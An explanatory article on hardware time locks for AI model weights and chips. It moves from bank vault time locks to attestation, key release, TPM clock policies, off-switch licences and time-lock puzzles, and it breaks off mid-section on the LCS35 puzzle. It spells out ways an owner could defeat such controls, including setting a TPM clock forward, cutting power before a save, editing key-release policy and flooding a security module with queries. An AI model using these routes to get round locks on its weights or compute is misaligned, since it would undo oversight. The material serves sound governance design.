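# Hardware-enforced time delays on access to AI model weights and compute

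## Weights, chips and locks that open only after a set time

A hardware time delay is a lock, built into a chip or a security module, that blocks access to an AI model or stops a computation from running until a set time has passed, even for the machine's owner. Banks have used a mechanical version for about 150 years. The time lock sits on the inside of the vault door and holds the bolts shut overnight or over a weekend, so even the correct combination won't open the door until the lock's clock runs out.

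### The bank time lock

By the 1860s American combination locks had become hard to defeat, so robbers began using threats or violence to get combinations from the people who knew them. The Circuit Court, D. Connecticut, described these "masked burglaries," which began in 1866, in *Yale Lock Manuf'g Co. and Others v. Norwich Nat. Bank* (1881), a patent case about time locks. Gangs often kidnapped a bank officer after hours and marched the officer to the vault.

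James Sargent, a lockmaker in Rochester, New York, had a remedy on the market by 1874, a time lock that blocked the same bolts as the combination lock and worked independently of it. Amos Holbrook had fitted a time lock at a bank in Milford, Massachusetts, in 1858, but fewer than a dozen Holbrook locks ever existed, according to *A brief history of the time lock industry*. Sargent's version sold more widely. The door opened only when both locks had released the bolts, and nobody could reach the time lock from outside because it needed no hole through the door. A captured officer could still give up the combination, but the door would stay shut until morning. In Great Barrington, the court noted, burglars forced the unlocking of the combination lock, heard the time lock ticking behind it, and gave up.

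Sargent kept the combination lock because a time lock alone would let anyone open the vault once the set hour came. A time delay on access to an AI model also needs a control on who gets access.

Bankers hesitated at first to buy a time lock because it "barred friend as well as foe", as Invention & Technology's *The Glory Of American Locks* puts it. The kidnappings changed their minds, and in 1874 they paid about $400 for one, sometimes as much as the safe itself cost. The lock did not strengthen the safe's walls. *Sargent & Greenleaf, Rochester, New York*, a collector's history, describes an 1893 report to the US Treasury on safe-breaking in which a hand-operated drill cut a four-inch hole through the side of a safe in under two hours.

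### Why makers fitted several clocks

If the clock in a time lock stops, the vault stays shut and the bank has to cut its way in. Sargent & Greenleaf and its main rival, Yale, therefore fitted their locks with two independent clock movements, either of which could release the door.

Suppose that one movement in a thousand stops over a weekend. With a single movement, one weekend in a thousand ends in a lockout. With two that fail independently, the figure is one in a million. But the door opens as soon as either clock runs out, so a movement that runs fast opens it early, and having two roughly doubles the chance of that. This suited banks because an early visitor still had to get past the combination lock. A designer who cares more about never opening early would require every clock to agree, which would cause more lockouts. Sargent had already offered that choice for combination locks in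 an 1868 patent, which the Hagley Museum quotes. The owner could set a pair of locks so that either one would open the door if the other failed, or so that two people had to meet to open it.

*A brief history of the time lock industry* reports no documented lockout with a properly maintained mechanical lock that had two or more movements in use. The rare lockouts came from users' mistakes, such as setting the lock with only one working movement, according to the chapter on four-movement locks in *Sargent & Greenleaf, Rochester, New York*. A second movement makes a lockout less likely only if it is running. Large vaults in the 1890s got locks with four movements, chiefly so that the lock could stay in service while one movement was away for repair.

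Power was a weak point of time locks from the start. The first Sargent & Greenleaf dials went up to 48 hours, but the springs could not drive the clock for that long, so the firm had to write to its customers telling them to wind it to no more than 46. A century later, makers tried electronic time locks, but dead batteries locked people out. Large vaults still mostly use clockwork.

### What there is to lock

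A large AI model is stored as files of numbers called *weights*, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with a usable copy of the weights can run the model without help from the company that trained it.

Developers encrypt weights because files are easy to copy, and a thief who takes encrypted files without the secret key cannot run them. RAND, the research organisation, advises encrypting weights in storage and in transit. NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, says that when a company supplies its model to run on somebody else's hardware, the biggest risk is theft by the hardware's owner. Encryption also makes a time delay much easier to build, because a key is only a few dozen bytes long and locking it protects every file encrypted with it.

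An *accelerator* is a specialised chip, such as a data-centre GPU, that developers use to train and run large models. Leading developers use them in large numbers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips as an example. A delay on computation has to hold on all of a developer's accelerators, or on enough of them that the rest are of little use.

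*Firmware* is software stored in a device that starts the hardware and controls it at a level below the operating system. The manufacturer can usually replace it with an update, so a time delay written in firmware is only as strong as the rule about who may update it.

That rule normally relies on a *digital signature*, a short piece of data that someone computes from a message using a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message, and the check fails if even one character has changed.

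*Secure boot* applies this check when a chip powers on. The chip tests the signature on its firmware before running it and does not start if the signature is wrong.

*Attestation* lets someone check a machine remotely before trusting it with a secret. The chip uses a private key, which should never leave it, to sign a statement of its identity and the software it is running. Google uses such a system to confirm that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, according to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

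Someone could hide tampering with a chip by replaying an attestation recorded before the tampering. To prevent this, the checking party sends a new *nonce*, a number used only once, with each request, and the chip includes it in what it signs. An old recording fails the check because it contains the wrong nonce.

### The four parts of a delay

Any hardware delay has a clock, a gate, a protected secret and a reset path. The clock measures the wait. The gate is the circuit or firmware that allows or blocks the locked action. The protected secret is something the action requires, usually a decryption key. The reset path covers every permitted way to shorten, extend, cancel or restart the delay.

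It is easy to forget to protect a time lock's settings, as the vault makers did at first. On early time locks, the person who wound the clocks could also reach the dials that set the opening hour. In 1876 Emory Stockwell patented a cover that locked the dials away and left holes for winding, though the Connecticut court thought this too obvious to deserve a patent. The Hall company sold cheaper locks with a single clock movement and added elaborate overrides in case it stopped, but an override is another way in that someone has to guard.

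Suppose a company rules that nobody may load a new model until 72 hours after asking to. An engineer who asks at nine on Monday morning must wait until nine on Thursday morning.

1. The engineer's machine requests the decryption key. A verifier sends a nonce, and the machine returns signed evidence about its processor, its accelerator and the software it has loaded.
2. The gate compares this evidence with a list of approved values. If anything differs, the request fails. If everything matches, the gate records the request, notes the clock's reading and withholds the key.
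3. The engineer tries again on Tuesday. The clock shows 24 hours and the gate refuses. If the lock is sound, neither a password nor physical possession of the machine changes the answer.
4. During the wait, an authoriser can use the reset path. An authoriser is a person or group whose signature the gate accepts. One may cancel the request or, if the rules allow, cut the wait short.
5. At nine on Thursday the clock shows 72 hours. The gate demands fresh attestation, because someone may have changed the software since Monday, and then releases the key into protected memory, where the machine decrypts the weights.

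Apart from the delay, time-locked release of model weights is very close to a procedure that companies can already set up. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the verifier sends a nonce, checks the evidence against reference values and policy, and rejects unexpected firmware, disabled security features and revoked credentials. If the evidence passes, a key broker, the service that holds the keys, sends the model key over a secure channel. None of the listed checks imposes a waiting period on a valid request, and the only one that concerns time rejects evidence that is too old.

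A delay on computation has the same four parts. The secret could be a key that the accelerator needs to start, and under some proposals the chip would not work without a signed licence. An attacker can defeat either kind of delay by beating just one part, whether by pushing the clock forward, getting round the gate, reading out the secret or obtaining a reset.

### What is on sale and what is not

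Most of the pieces exist somewhere as products. The gaps are widest at the clock.

| Part | In commercial products | Research prototypes and paper designs |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | Ordinary real-time clocks; performance counters, which the user can reset | Clocks and meters that the owner of the chip cannot alter; timers that keep measuring without power |
| Gate | Secure boot; key release after attestation; Intel On Demand, which unlocks certain chip features for customers who buy a licence | A gate that also requires a minimum wait; licences covering all of an accelerator's work |
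| Protected secret | Encrypted weights readable only in protected memory; security modules that erase their keys when they detect tampering | Tamper-responsive enclosures that can cope with the heat of an AI accelerator |
| Reset path | Revocation of access; emergency access under separate approval | Chips that reject a change of rules unless several governments have signed it |

The middle column makes current products look more suitable than they are, because makers designed most of them to protect a machine's owner from other people, whereas a time delay may have to hold against the owner. O'Gara and colleagues point out that trusted execution environments, the protected areas of a processor in which confidential work runs, do not defend against an untrusted operator who physically has the hardware. CNAS made the same point about commercial security features in general, and estimated in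 January 2024 that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to harden them. Licences that an accelerator uses up as it works were still a proposal in CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (December 2024).

Software for controlling who may decrypt weights is developing faster. In September 2026 the company OPAQUE released Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard under which weights stay encrypted until the receiving machine meets conditions signed by the model's builder. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reports that OPAQUE ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. The public release is a developer preview. Its demonstration runs in one ordinary program with made-up evidence and a placeholder key, and its 91 tests check the protocol's logic without using real hardware. OPAQUE also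 acknowledges a more basic limit, which is that a valid signature looks the same whether it was made by the chip or by an attacker who had extracted the chip's key.

A news search on 6 December 2026 found no accelerator on sale that enforces a minimum wait. The search was not exhaustive and would probably miss one built for a company's own data centres. Nvidia's latest controls deal with where chips are. On 30 November it said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies the identity and location of chips and already covers more than 100,000 of them, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The Chip Security Act, still before Congress, would also reveal where a chip is but would not let anyone switch it off, as Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede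 rastrear* (2026) explains.

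## Stating what the delay must guarantee

Before choosing existing parts for a time lock, its builders should write down whom the delay binds, what starts the timer, what the lock blocks, how long the delay lasts, which measure of time applies, and what the lock does when something fails. "A 30-day delay on the weights" is too vague because it leaves open whether the 30 days start when training ends or when somebody asks for the key, whether they include days when the machine is off, and what happens if the clock stops on day 20.

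The rest of the design depends on whom the delay must bind. If it must bind the owner, for example, the lock can't rely on a clock that the owner can set.

The 30-day delay should also start only after the weights exist. If a company could file a request for "our next model", it could file in January, finish training in March and load the weights at once, because the 30 days would have ended in February. Requiring the request to identify the finished files by their *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from a file, prevents this because nobody can compute the hash before the file exists.

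The lock should block a step that the forbidden action requires. In *Tessera* (2026), a design for AI chips in edge devices, only one particular chip can decrypt the key to the weights, and it does so each time it loads the model. A 30-day wait would go immediately before that decryption.

### Minimum wait, expiry and usage allowance

People use "delay" for rules that work quite differently.

- A **minimum wait** forbids something until a set time has passed. For example, nobody may load a new model's weights until 30 days after asking.
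- An **expiry** ends a permission after a set time unless someone renews it. For example, an outside tester may run a model for seven days, and then the machine erases the key.
- A **usage allowance** permits a fixed amount of work, however long the work takes. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, gives the example of a licence for 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The chip subtracts cycles as it runs. At zero it halts until it receives another licence.

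The last two are easy to confuse. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a budget of arithmetic operations under a heading about time-limited access. But a company that leaves its chips idle for a month uses up a month of a time limit and may use none of a budget of operations. It could also save licences and use them after the regulator has stopped issuing new ones, which Petrie calls stockpiling. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a real-time clock that makes unused licences expire, which combines an allowance with an expiry.

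Whether a fast or a slow clock does harm depends on whether it is timing a minimum wait or an expiry. A clock that runs 10% fast ends a 30-day wait after about 27 days, and one that runs 10% slow lets the tester's seven-day permission last nearly eight. The opposite errors are only a nuisance, since a slow clock makes the developer wait longer and a fast one ends the tester's permission early.

A requirement must therefore specify whether a fast or a slow clock is dangerous. NXP's *RTC Timekeeping Accuracy* (2026) explains that the quartz crystals in most real-time clocks run slower when they are much hotter or colder than 25 °C. An owner who heats a clock that lacks temperature compensation only lengthens a minimum wait, but can use the same method to keep an expiring permission valid for longer than intended.

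### Which kind of time to count

*Wall-clock time* is ordinary elapsed time, which passes whether or not the machine is on. *Powered time* accumulates only while the timer has power. A count of cycles or operations measures how much work the chip has done.

| What the lock counts | If the owner switches the machine off | If the owner changes the chip's clock speed |
|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | No effect, provided the clock has its own power | No effect, provided the clock keeps its own rate |
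| Powered time | The count pauses | No effect, provided the timer keeps its own rate |
| Clock cycles | The count pauses | The count speeds up or slows down |
| Operations performed | The count pauses | The count speeds up or slows down, and also depends on how busy the chip is |

Under a minimum wait, pausing the count only makes the owner wait longer, but under an expiry it lets the owner keep access past the limit. This can happen with the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard security chip for computers. Its specification, *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) from the industry group TCG, lets the chip save its clock reading to permanent memory as rarely as about every 70 minutes. An owner can switch the machine on, use a key that is about to expire, and cut the power before the next save. The clock then restarts from the old reading, so the owner can repeat this indefinitely.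 TCG suggests limiting reboots as well as time, for instance by allowing access for 20 minutes or two reboots.

The TPM clock is no better for enforcing a minimum wait, because the owner can set it forward. tpm2-tools' *tpm2_setclock(1)* documents a command that does this and uses the owner's authorisation by default. If a 30-day wait relied on this clock alone, the owner could end it immediately with one command.

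Cycles are also a poor measure for a minimum wait. A chip running at one billion cycles a second counts about 2.6 × 10<sup>15</sup> in 30 days, and a chip running at two billion reaches that count in 15 days. Cycles suit a usage allowance better. Petrie chose them because every AI chip can count them and they track the time a chip spends in use more closely than other measures do. The example licence would last 11.6 days at the lower speed and 5.8 days at the higher. But a chip can do a lot or very little in each cycle, so a rule meant to limit the size of a training run should count arithmetic operations.

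### The error budget for 30 days

Over thirty days, or 2,592,000 seconds, a clock with an error of 20 parts per million (ppm) may gain or lose about 52 seconds.

To guarantee a wait of at least 30 days when the clock may run fast or slow by a fraction *e*, the designer should set the gate to count 30 × (1 + *e*) days. The gate then opens after exactly 30 real days with the fastest permitted clock, and after 30 × (1 + *e*) / (1 − *e*) real days with the slowest.

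| Clock error | Gain or loss in 30 days | Setting that guarantees 30 days | Latest opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ppm | 52 seconds | 30 days 52 seconds | 1.7 minutes late |
| 0.5% | 3.6 hours | 30 days 3.6 hours | 7.2 hours late |
| 1.2% | 8.6 hours | 30 days 8.6 hours | 17.5 hours late |
| 10% | 3 days | 33 days | 6.7 days late |
| 15% | 4.5 days | 34.5 days | 10.6 days late |

NXP gives ±20 ppm as a common tolerance for a crystal at 25 °C. Silicon Labs' *Real-Time Clock (RTC) Drift Management* lists ±1.2% for a simple oscillator without a crystal, and TCG allows an error of 15% in a TPM's clock.

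For an expiry, the designer subtracts the clock error instead. If the clock can run up to 10% fast or slow, a permission that must never outlast seven days must be set to 6.3 days. If the clock runs 10% fast, the user gets only 5.7 days.

The software that keeps a server's clock in step with the network may be a larger source of error than the crystal. NXP's figures for a typical crystal show it losing more than five minutes in 30 days at 85 °C. The software corrects the time by running the clock slightly fast or slow. *Can We Rely On Timers For Distributed Algorithms?*, a post about timers in database servers, puts the maximum correction at 1,000 ppm and the crystal's worst-case error at 50 ppm. If both errors were in the same direction for 30 days, the clock would be 45 minutes out. This figure is pessimistic because corrections normally bring a clock closer to the right time, but an owner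 who controls the software could cause an error that large.

All of this covers clocks that run at the wrong rate, but not clocks that jump. *SoK* (Nasrullah and Anwar, 2025) describes an ideal clock as one that only moves forward, keeps a constant rate, and matches a reference clock's rate and starting date. A margin can absorb a small error in rate, but no sensible margin can absorb a clock set a month ahead. The requirement must therefore state separately that nobody can set the clock.

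### Failing open and failing closed

A lock *fails open* if a fault releases it, and *fails closed* if a fault keeps it shut. Vault makers could reasonably favour locks that fail open, because a burglar outside the vault could not easily stop the clock inside it. But the owner of a data centre can cut the power, and this would be the easiest way to skip the delay if a power cut opened the gate.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes an AI chip design that fails closed throughout. Thousands of small circuits on the chip each hold a usage allowance, which is zero whenever the chip powers on. When its allowance runs out, each circuit stops the part of the chip it controls. The chip needs regular permission to keep running because an "off" signal might never reach a chip that its owner has shielded or kept offline in an unknown place.

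One drawback is that a broken network connection would stop chips whose owners had done nothing wrong, so Petrie proposes licences that last for days, long enough to restore contact or even carry new licences in by hand. Longer licences make control slower, since a chip with a fresh week-long licence can keep working for another week after the authoriser decides to stop it. Another drawback is that if someone destroyed every copy of the keys that sign licences, all the chips would stop permanently. The proposed remedy is to keep encrypted backups of the keys in several places.

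A requirement to "fail closed" does not specify how a minimum wait should continue after an interruption. If the clock loses power on day 20, the gate could resume from day 20, restart from zero or erase the key. Resuming is the least disruptive option, but it relies on a saved record that the owner cannot alter. Restarting is simpler to secure but can lengthen the wait. If the clock has a 1% chance of losing power on any given day, it has only a 74% chance of running for 30 days without interruption, and restarts raise the average wait to about 35 days. A battery for the clock would be a cheap way to reduce these interruptions.

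Erasing the key is the harshest response, because without a backup the weights are lost. O'Gara and colleagues raise the possibility of treating a complete loss of power like detected tampering, which could mean erasing the key. This makes sense if cutting the power also disables the tamper sensors. Otherwise, an ordinary electrical fault could needlessly destroy a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

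### Copies and chips outside the lock

A timer has no effect on an unencrypted, or *plaintext*, copy made before the lock closed. Training creates many chances to make one, because developers save the weights repeatedly in case a run crashes. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each is two terabytes, which fits on a single ordinary drive. The developer therefore has to encrypt the weights, including the intermediate saves, before they leave the training machines. Even then, the lock is not proof that nobody kept a copy.

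A delay on computation has a similar gap, since it applies only to chips that contain the gate. O'Gara and colleagues warn that manufacturers are making growing numbers of chips without such mechanisms, so each year of development leaves more chips that the delay doesn't cover. Some customers have also connected large numbers of gaming GPUs to train AI, against Nvidia's terms of service. If training dangerous models on consumer devices became practical, many of the hardware controls that O'Gara and colleagues discuss would no longer be enough. A lock on the decryption key does not have this gap, as long as no plaintext copy of the weights leaks.

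A developer could also make an equivalent model. It could use the same data and code to train the model again on chips outside the lock. It could use *distillation*, which trains a new model to imitate the outputs of an existing one. Distillation can't use a model that nobody has been able to run, but it might work with a similar earlier model. Or the developer could load an older version whose delay has ended and train it further, which produces new weights that have not gone through the delay.

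These routes limit how long a useful delay can be. If retraining would take three months, waiting out a 30-day delay would be faster. A one-year delay would give the developer a strong reason to retrain, unless the lock also covered the chips needed to do it.

### A specification for a 30-day wait

Suppose a developer must wait 30 days before loading a new model and can tolerate one extra day of delay in normal operation. The formula for the latest opening then allows a clock error of up to about 1.6%. A crystal meets this limit easily and an oscillator with 1.2% error meets it narrowly, but a timer with 10% error does not. The specification below uses these figures, requires the wait to restart after a clock failure, and reserves erasure for tampering.

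| Question | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | The developer that owns the machines, its staff and administrators, and any software they run, including AI systems |
| What does it protect? | One version of a model's weights, identified by the hash of the encrypted files |
| What starts the timer? | The gate accepts a signed request that names the hash and the machine |
| What does it block? | Release of the decryption key into the machine's protected memory |
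| How long? | Never less than 30 days; no more than 31 in normal running |
| Which time? | Wall-clock time, including time when the machine is off |
| How accurate a clock? | Within 1.6% in either direction, with the gate set to count 30 days and 12 hours; nobody can set the clock forward or back |
| What if the clock or its record fails? | The gate stays shut and the wait restarts from zero |
| What if the lock detects tampering? | The machine erases its copy of the key; the authorisers hold a backup |
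| Who may change the wait? | An authoriser may cancel the request; only a quorum, a set number of keyholders signing together, may shorten the wait, and the developer cannot form one alone |
| What happens at the end? | The gate checks the machine's attestation again and releases the key for that version on that machine only |
| What must hold outside the lock? | The developer encrypts the weights before they leave the training machines and keeps no plaintext copy |
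| What does it not cover? | Copies made earlier, retrained or distilled equivalents, and work on other chips that does not need these weights |

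## Delaying weights by withholding the decryption key

The 30-day lock blocks only the release of a decryption key into a machine's protected memory. During the wait, the developer can copy the encrypted weights to a data centre, install the software and test the network, but can't run the model.

### From encrypted file to running model

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes how to deliver a key to only one approved machine. The model runs in an *enclave*, a program whose memory the processor hides from everything else on the machine, including the operating system.

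The design encrypts the weights with a data key and encrypts the data key with a wrapping key. The wrapping key stays in a key service, so the developer can safely store the encrypted data key next to the weights.

1. When training ends, the developer encrypts the weights with the data key, has the key service wrap that key, and destroys the plaintext.
2. The machine's operator copies the encrypted weights and the wrapped key onto it and starts the enclave.
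3. The enclave generates a temporary pair of keys. It keeps the private one and puts the public one into its attestation, which the hardware signs.
4. The enclave sends the attestation and the wrapped data key to the key service. The service checks the signature and the software, unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the enclave's public key and sends it back. Anyone who intercepts the reply can't read it, because the private key has never left the enclave.
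5. The enclave recovers the data key, decrypts the weights and loads them into the accelerator.

A minimum wait belongs in the middle of step 4, after the checks and before the unwrapping.

| Stage | Where plaintext weights exist | Where a usable data key exists |
|---|---|---|
| End of training | On the training machines and in every unencrypted save | Nowhere yet |
| Encryption | On the machine that does the encrypting, until someone wipes it | On the same machine |
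| Storage, copying and the 30-day wait | Nowhere, if the developer destroyed every earlier copy | Nowhere; only the wrapped form exists |
| Release | Nowhere | Briefly in the key service, then in the enclave |
| Running | In the enclave and the accelerator's memory | In the enclave |

The last row doesn't show a weak point, the connection between the main processor and the accelerator. Some accelerators, including Nvidia's H100, have their own protected environment, so the processor's enclave can encrypt the weights again before sending them to the accelerator. In a stricter version, only the accelerator gets the key, and the rest of the machine passes along data it cannot read. If the accelerator has no protected environment, the weights cross the connection as plaintext, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic call "not airtight".

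The first row matters more for a delay. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest two ways to deal with the plaintext that training leaves behind. The developer can harden the training servers and destroy the plaintext right after encryption, or it can train the model inside an enclave so that no plaintext exists outside it. Hardening is enough to stop thieves, but it does little to reassure a regulator who suspects the developer, since nobody can prove that no copy remains. The Pattern Labs and Anthropic paper does not cover how to design enclave training.

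### Who can edit the release rule

A key service grants access according to a written policy, so anyone who can edit the policy can in effect decrypt the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an intruder who takes over a developer's administrator account at a cloud provider. The intruder finds the encrypted weights and their key, adds a line to the policy and decrypts the weights. A similar edit would remove a 30-day wait written into the policy.

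The key service can run in three places. The easiest is the cloud provider's own service, which often has built-in rules for enclaves, but both the provider and the developer's administrators can then bypass the policy. Using a server the developer owns avoids relying on the cloud provider, but requires building the attestation checks from scratch. This is a reasonable way to protect the developer from everyone else, but it can't delay the developer, who controls the server.

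The service can also run inside the enclave, where it generates the key and never lets it out. RAND's two highest security levels for model weights effectively require this. Of the three options, this one suits a delay best, because changing the rule would mean changing the enclave's software, and the attestation would then no longer match. Some enclaves have no permanent storage, so a key service running in one has to stay switched on and keep its key in encrypted memory. With the 1% daily chance of a power failure assumed earlier, it would have a 26% chance of losing the key within 30 days, so somebody would need to keep a backup, which would also have to be locked.

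The authorisers could also keep the wrapping key on a server they run. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that any outsider who runs the key service can decrypt the weights if they obtain the encrypted files, so the authorisers should never have those files.

The list of approved enclave programs also has to be kept current during the wait. If researchers find a flaw in an approved program, an attacker can run the old version, pass attestation and use the flaw to extract whatever the enclave decrypts. Thirty days is long enough for such a flaw to come to light, so the check on the last day has to use that day's list, not the list from the day of the request.

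### What key release could do in 2023 and can do now

In November 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, and Mithril Security, a startup, published a working example of a system for leasing AI models. *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) describes how a model's owner could lease it to a borrower who ran it on their own machines. An Intel enclave kept the weights hidden, reported how much computing the borrower used, and gave the owner an off-switch that the borrower could not remove. The Institute said the system was not necessarily deployable as it stood, because it ran on ordinary Intel processors, which are slow for AI, and because vulnerabilities to certain hardware attacks still needed fixing. The off-switch let the owner end the borrower's permission to use the model, but the demonstration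 had no minimum wait.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell confidential computing, and some cloud key services can restrict a key's release to an enclave that proves what it is running. NVIDIA's key-release procedure and OPAQUE's open standard, both described earlier, now do the same for accelerators. None of the developers' documentation describes a rule that delays a valid request for a key.

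The closest proposal is what Pattern Labs and Anthropic call controlled availability. For particularly risky models, they suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when an enclave needs the weights, so that an intruder has fewer chances to request the key. If the authorisers left the service disconnected for 30 days after each request, this would become a delay that a company could set up this year, enforced by people instead of a clock.

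### A security module that checks its clock

A TPM, the standard security chip described earlier, can enforce the delay itself. It can *seal* a key, which means encrypting it and later releasing it only if certain conditions hold. The command TPM2_PolicyCounterTimer adds a condition about time. According to tpm2-tools' *tpm2_policycountertimer(1)*, this condition can test two running times in milliseconds (called time and clock), the number of resets, the number of restarts, and a flag that shows whether the clock reading is safe to rely on.

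Debian's *policycountertimer* lists the available comparisons, such as "equal to" and "less than". A minimum wait needs "greater than or equal to".

The specification set the gate to 30 days and 12 hours, or 2,635,200,000 milliseconds, to allow for clock error. Suppose that the TPM's clock reads 5,000,000,000 when the gate accepts the request, after about 58 days of running. The rule in words is then:

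> Release the data key only if the clock reads 7,635,200,000 milliseconds or more, and the machine has started with the approved software.

A second, separate condition requires the machine's boot measurements to match approved values. Without it, the TPM would release the key to any program that requested it on the right day.

The command compares the clock with a fixed number, so it can't express "30 days after the request". Someone has to read the clock and seal the key again for each request, and whoever does this must have the key in usable form. If the developer did the sealing, they would already have the key and the delay wouldn't restrict them. An authoriser's key service should do it instead, or an enclave that erases the key afterwards.

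People seem to have used this command mainly to make keys or secrets expire. The Linux developer James Bottomley calls expiring keys its most useful application and gives the example of a key that stops working once the TPM has been on for 100 seconds. The *tpm2_policycountertimer* manual page on man.uex.se gives the example of a secret that can be opened only in the first minute after a restart. Reversing the time comparison in either example would impose a minimum wait instead.

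If the TPM cannot write to its permanent memory, its clock stops, and Android's copy of the TPM code makes the command return an error, which is the right response for enforcing a minimum wait. The clock is still poorly suited to enforcing delays because it stops whenever the machine is off and the owner can set it forward. A sealed key can therefore delay an employee or a thief who lacks the owner's authorisation, but not the owner.

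Companies that guard many keys use hardware security modules, which are larger and sturdier than a TPM. A September 2026 attack by researchers in San Diego and Nancy affects some of them. It works on *raw* RSA, a bare form of RSA that processes any number a user submits. The researchers tried it on Thales Luna modules. According to Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*, the attacker first has the module process billions of numbers with its private key, which cuts the remaining work to break a 2,048-bit key from 2<sup>112</sup> operations to 2<sup>90</sup>, still far out of reach. For a 1,024-bit key, the work falls to 2<sup>65</sup> operations, which a government might manage.

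An owner could send the module a billion queries during a 30-day wait at fewer than 400 a second. The module should therefore refuse every operation with the wrapping key until the wait ends, and the designer should not let other systems share that key.

### Keyholders who publish on a schedule

The clock can be outside the machine. In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996) proposed agents who each publish a new secret number at fixed times, such as every hour. Anyone can ask an agent to encrypt a message with the secret it will publish at some future hour. The agent returns the encrypted message and stores nothing. Once the agent publishes that secret, anyone who has the encrypted message can read it.

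One dishonest agent could sell its secrets early. The user can guard against this by splitting the data key into, say, eight shares, any five of which can rebuild it, and having a different agent encrypt each share. The key then stays locked as long as fewer than five agents leak, and it opens on time as long as at least five are still publishing.

*drand* is a public network that works on a similar principle today. Its operators, a group of organisations called the League of Entropy, jointly sign a new round number every few seconds. Each signature is also the decryption key for anything encrypted to that round. Users can encrypt on their own with the network's public key, whereas an earlier scheme by Rivest and colleagues required each agent to publish a separate public key for every future date, which came to 3.6 megabytes for 50 years of daily keys. drand's security also assumes that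 too few operators will collude to reach the signing threshold. If enough did, they could sign next month's round today and decrypt everything locked until then, and outsiders might never know.

Withholding the key is useful for delaying access to an AI developer's weights because the wait runs in calendar time. It continues while the machine is off, and the owner has no clock to tamper with. The agents in the 1996 scheme also include the current time in each signed reply. A developer that submitted the hash of its encrypted weights would receive dated proof that those exact files existed, which is required to start the 30-day wait.

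This method has three drawbacks. The published secret opens the weights for everyone who has the encrypted files, including anyone who stole them before the release date. The authorisers can't cancel the release, because the network publishes one secret for all its users and won't withhold it for one company. And nobody can check the contents of a locked message before the date, so a developer could lock up a meaningless number and keep the real key.

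Splitting the data key in two addresses the first two drawbacks. The user locks one half until the date, while the authorisers' key service holds the other and releases it only to an attested enclave. The model can then run only after the date and on an approved machine, and the authorisers can cancel by withholding their half. To address the third drawback, an enclave running published code could generate the data key, encrypt the weights and lock the halves itself, with an attestation to show that it did.

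### Time-lock puzzles

Rivest and colleagues also devised an encryption method that doesn't need anyone to hold the key. The key is the answer to a calculation with a known number of steps, and nobody knows how to run those steps in parallel.

The puzzle-maker picks two large secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and publishes their product *n*, called the modulus, with a starting number *a* and a number of steps *t*. The solver has to find

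*b* = *a*<sup>2<sup>*t*</sup></sup> mod *n*

which means squaring *a*, keeping the remainder after division by *n*, squaring that, and so on *t* times. The puzzle-maker also publishes the sum of *b* and the data key, so whoever finds *b* can subtract it and get the key. To make a puzzle last *T* seconds on a machine that does *S* squarings a second, the puzzle-maker sets *t* = *S* × *T*.

With *n* = 253, *a* = 2 and *t* = 10, repeated squaring modulo *n* gives 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202 and 71. Each result depends on the one before, so the work can't be split among several computers. A puzzle based on guessing a short key would be much weaker, because a thousand computers could each search a different part of the range and finish a thousand times sooner.

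Someone who knows that 253 = 11 × 23 can take a shortcut. Powers of 2 modulo 253 repeat every (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) steps, here 220, so the exponent 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, can be replaced by its remainder after division by 220, which is 144. The result, 2<sup>144</sup> mod 253, is also 71. The shortcut saves little work in this small example, but with a 2,048-bit modulus the reduced exponent has at most 2,048 bits, and the calculation takes a few thousand multiplications even when *t* is in the trillions.

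The puzzle-maker uses the shortcut to prepare the puzzle and must then destroy the factors *p* and *q*. The scheme needs no keyholder, but everyone still has to trust the puzzle-maker. A developer that made its own puzzle could keep the factors and solve it in a fraction of a second, so an authoriser or an enclave would have to make the puzzle.

Parallel processing might offer another shortcut. *Time-Lock Puzzles from Randomized Encodings* (Bitansky, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2015) requires a puzzle to resist attackers with very large numbers of parallel processors, but Rivest and colleagues did not prove that theirs does. They wrote that repeated squaring seemed to be sequential and that they knew of no obvious way to split it among processors, apart from a small gain within each squaring.

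The delay from a puzzle runs only while someone is working on it. If someone starts a ten-year puzzle five years late, they get the answer about 15 years after it was set. Rivest and colleagues thought puzzles were best for delays of under a month, and recommended trusted agents wherever the timing had to be precise.

### LCS35, the 35-year puzzle that took 20

In April 1999 Rivest published a puzzle for the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. Its answer would open a time capsule. Finding the answer required roughly 80 trillion squarings, which Rivest meant to take until about 2034. Rivest writes in *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions* that the estimate started at 3,000 squarings a second and assumed computers would get 22% faster each year until 2012 and 7.5% faster each year after that. At those rates, speed increases about 65-fold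 over 35 years, to 195,000 squarings a second.

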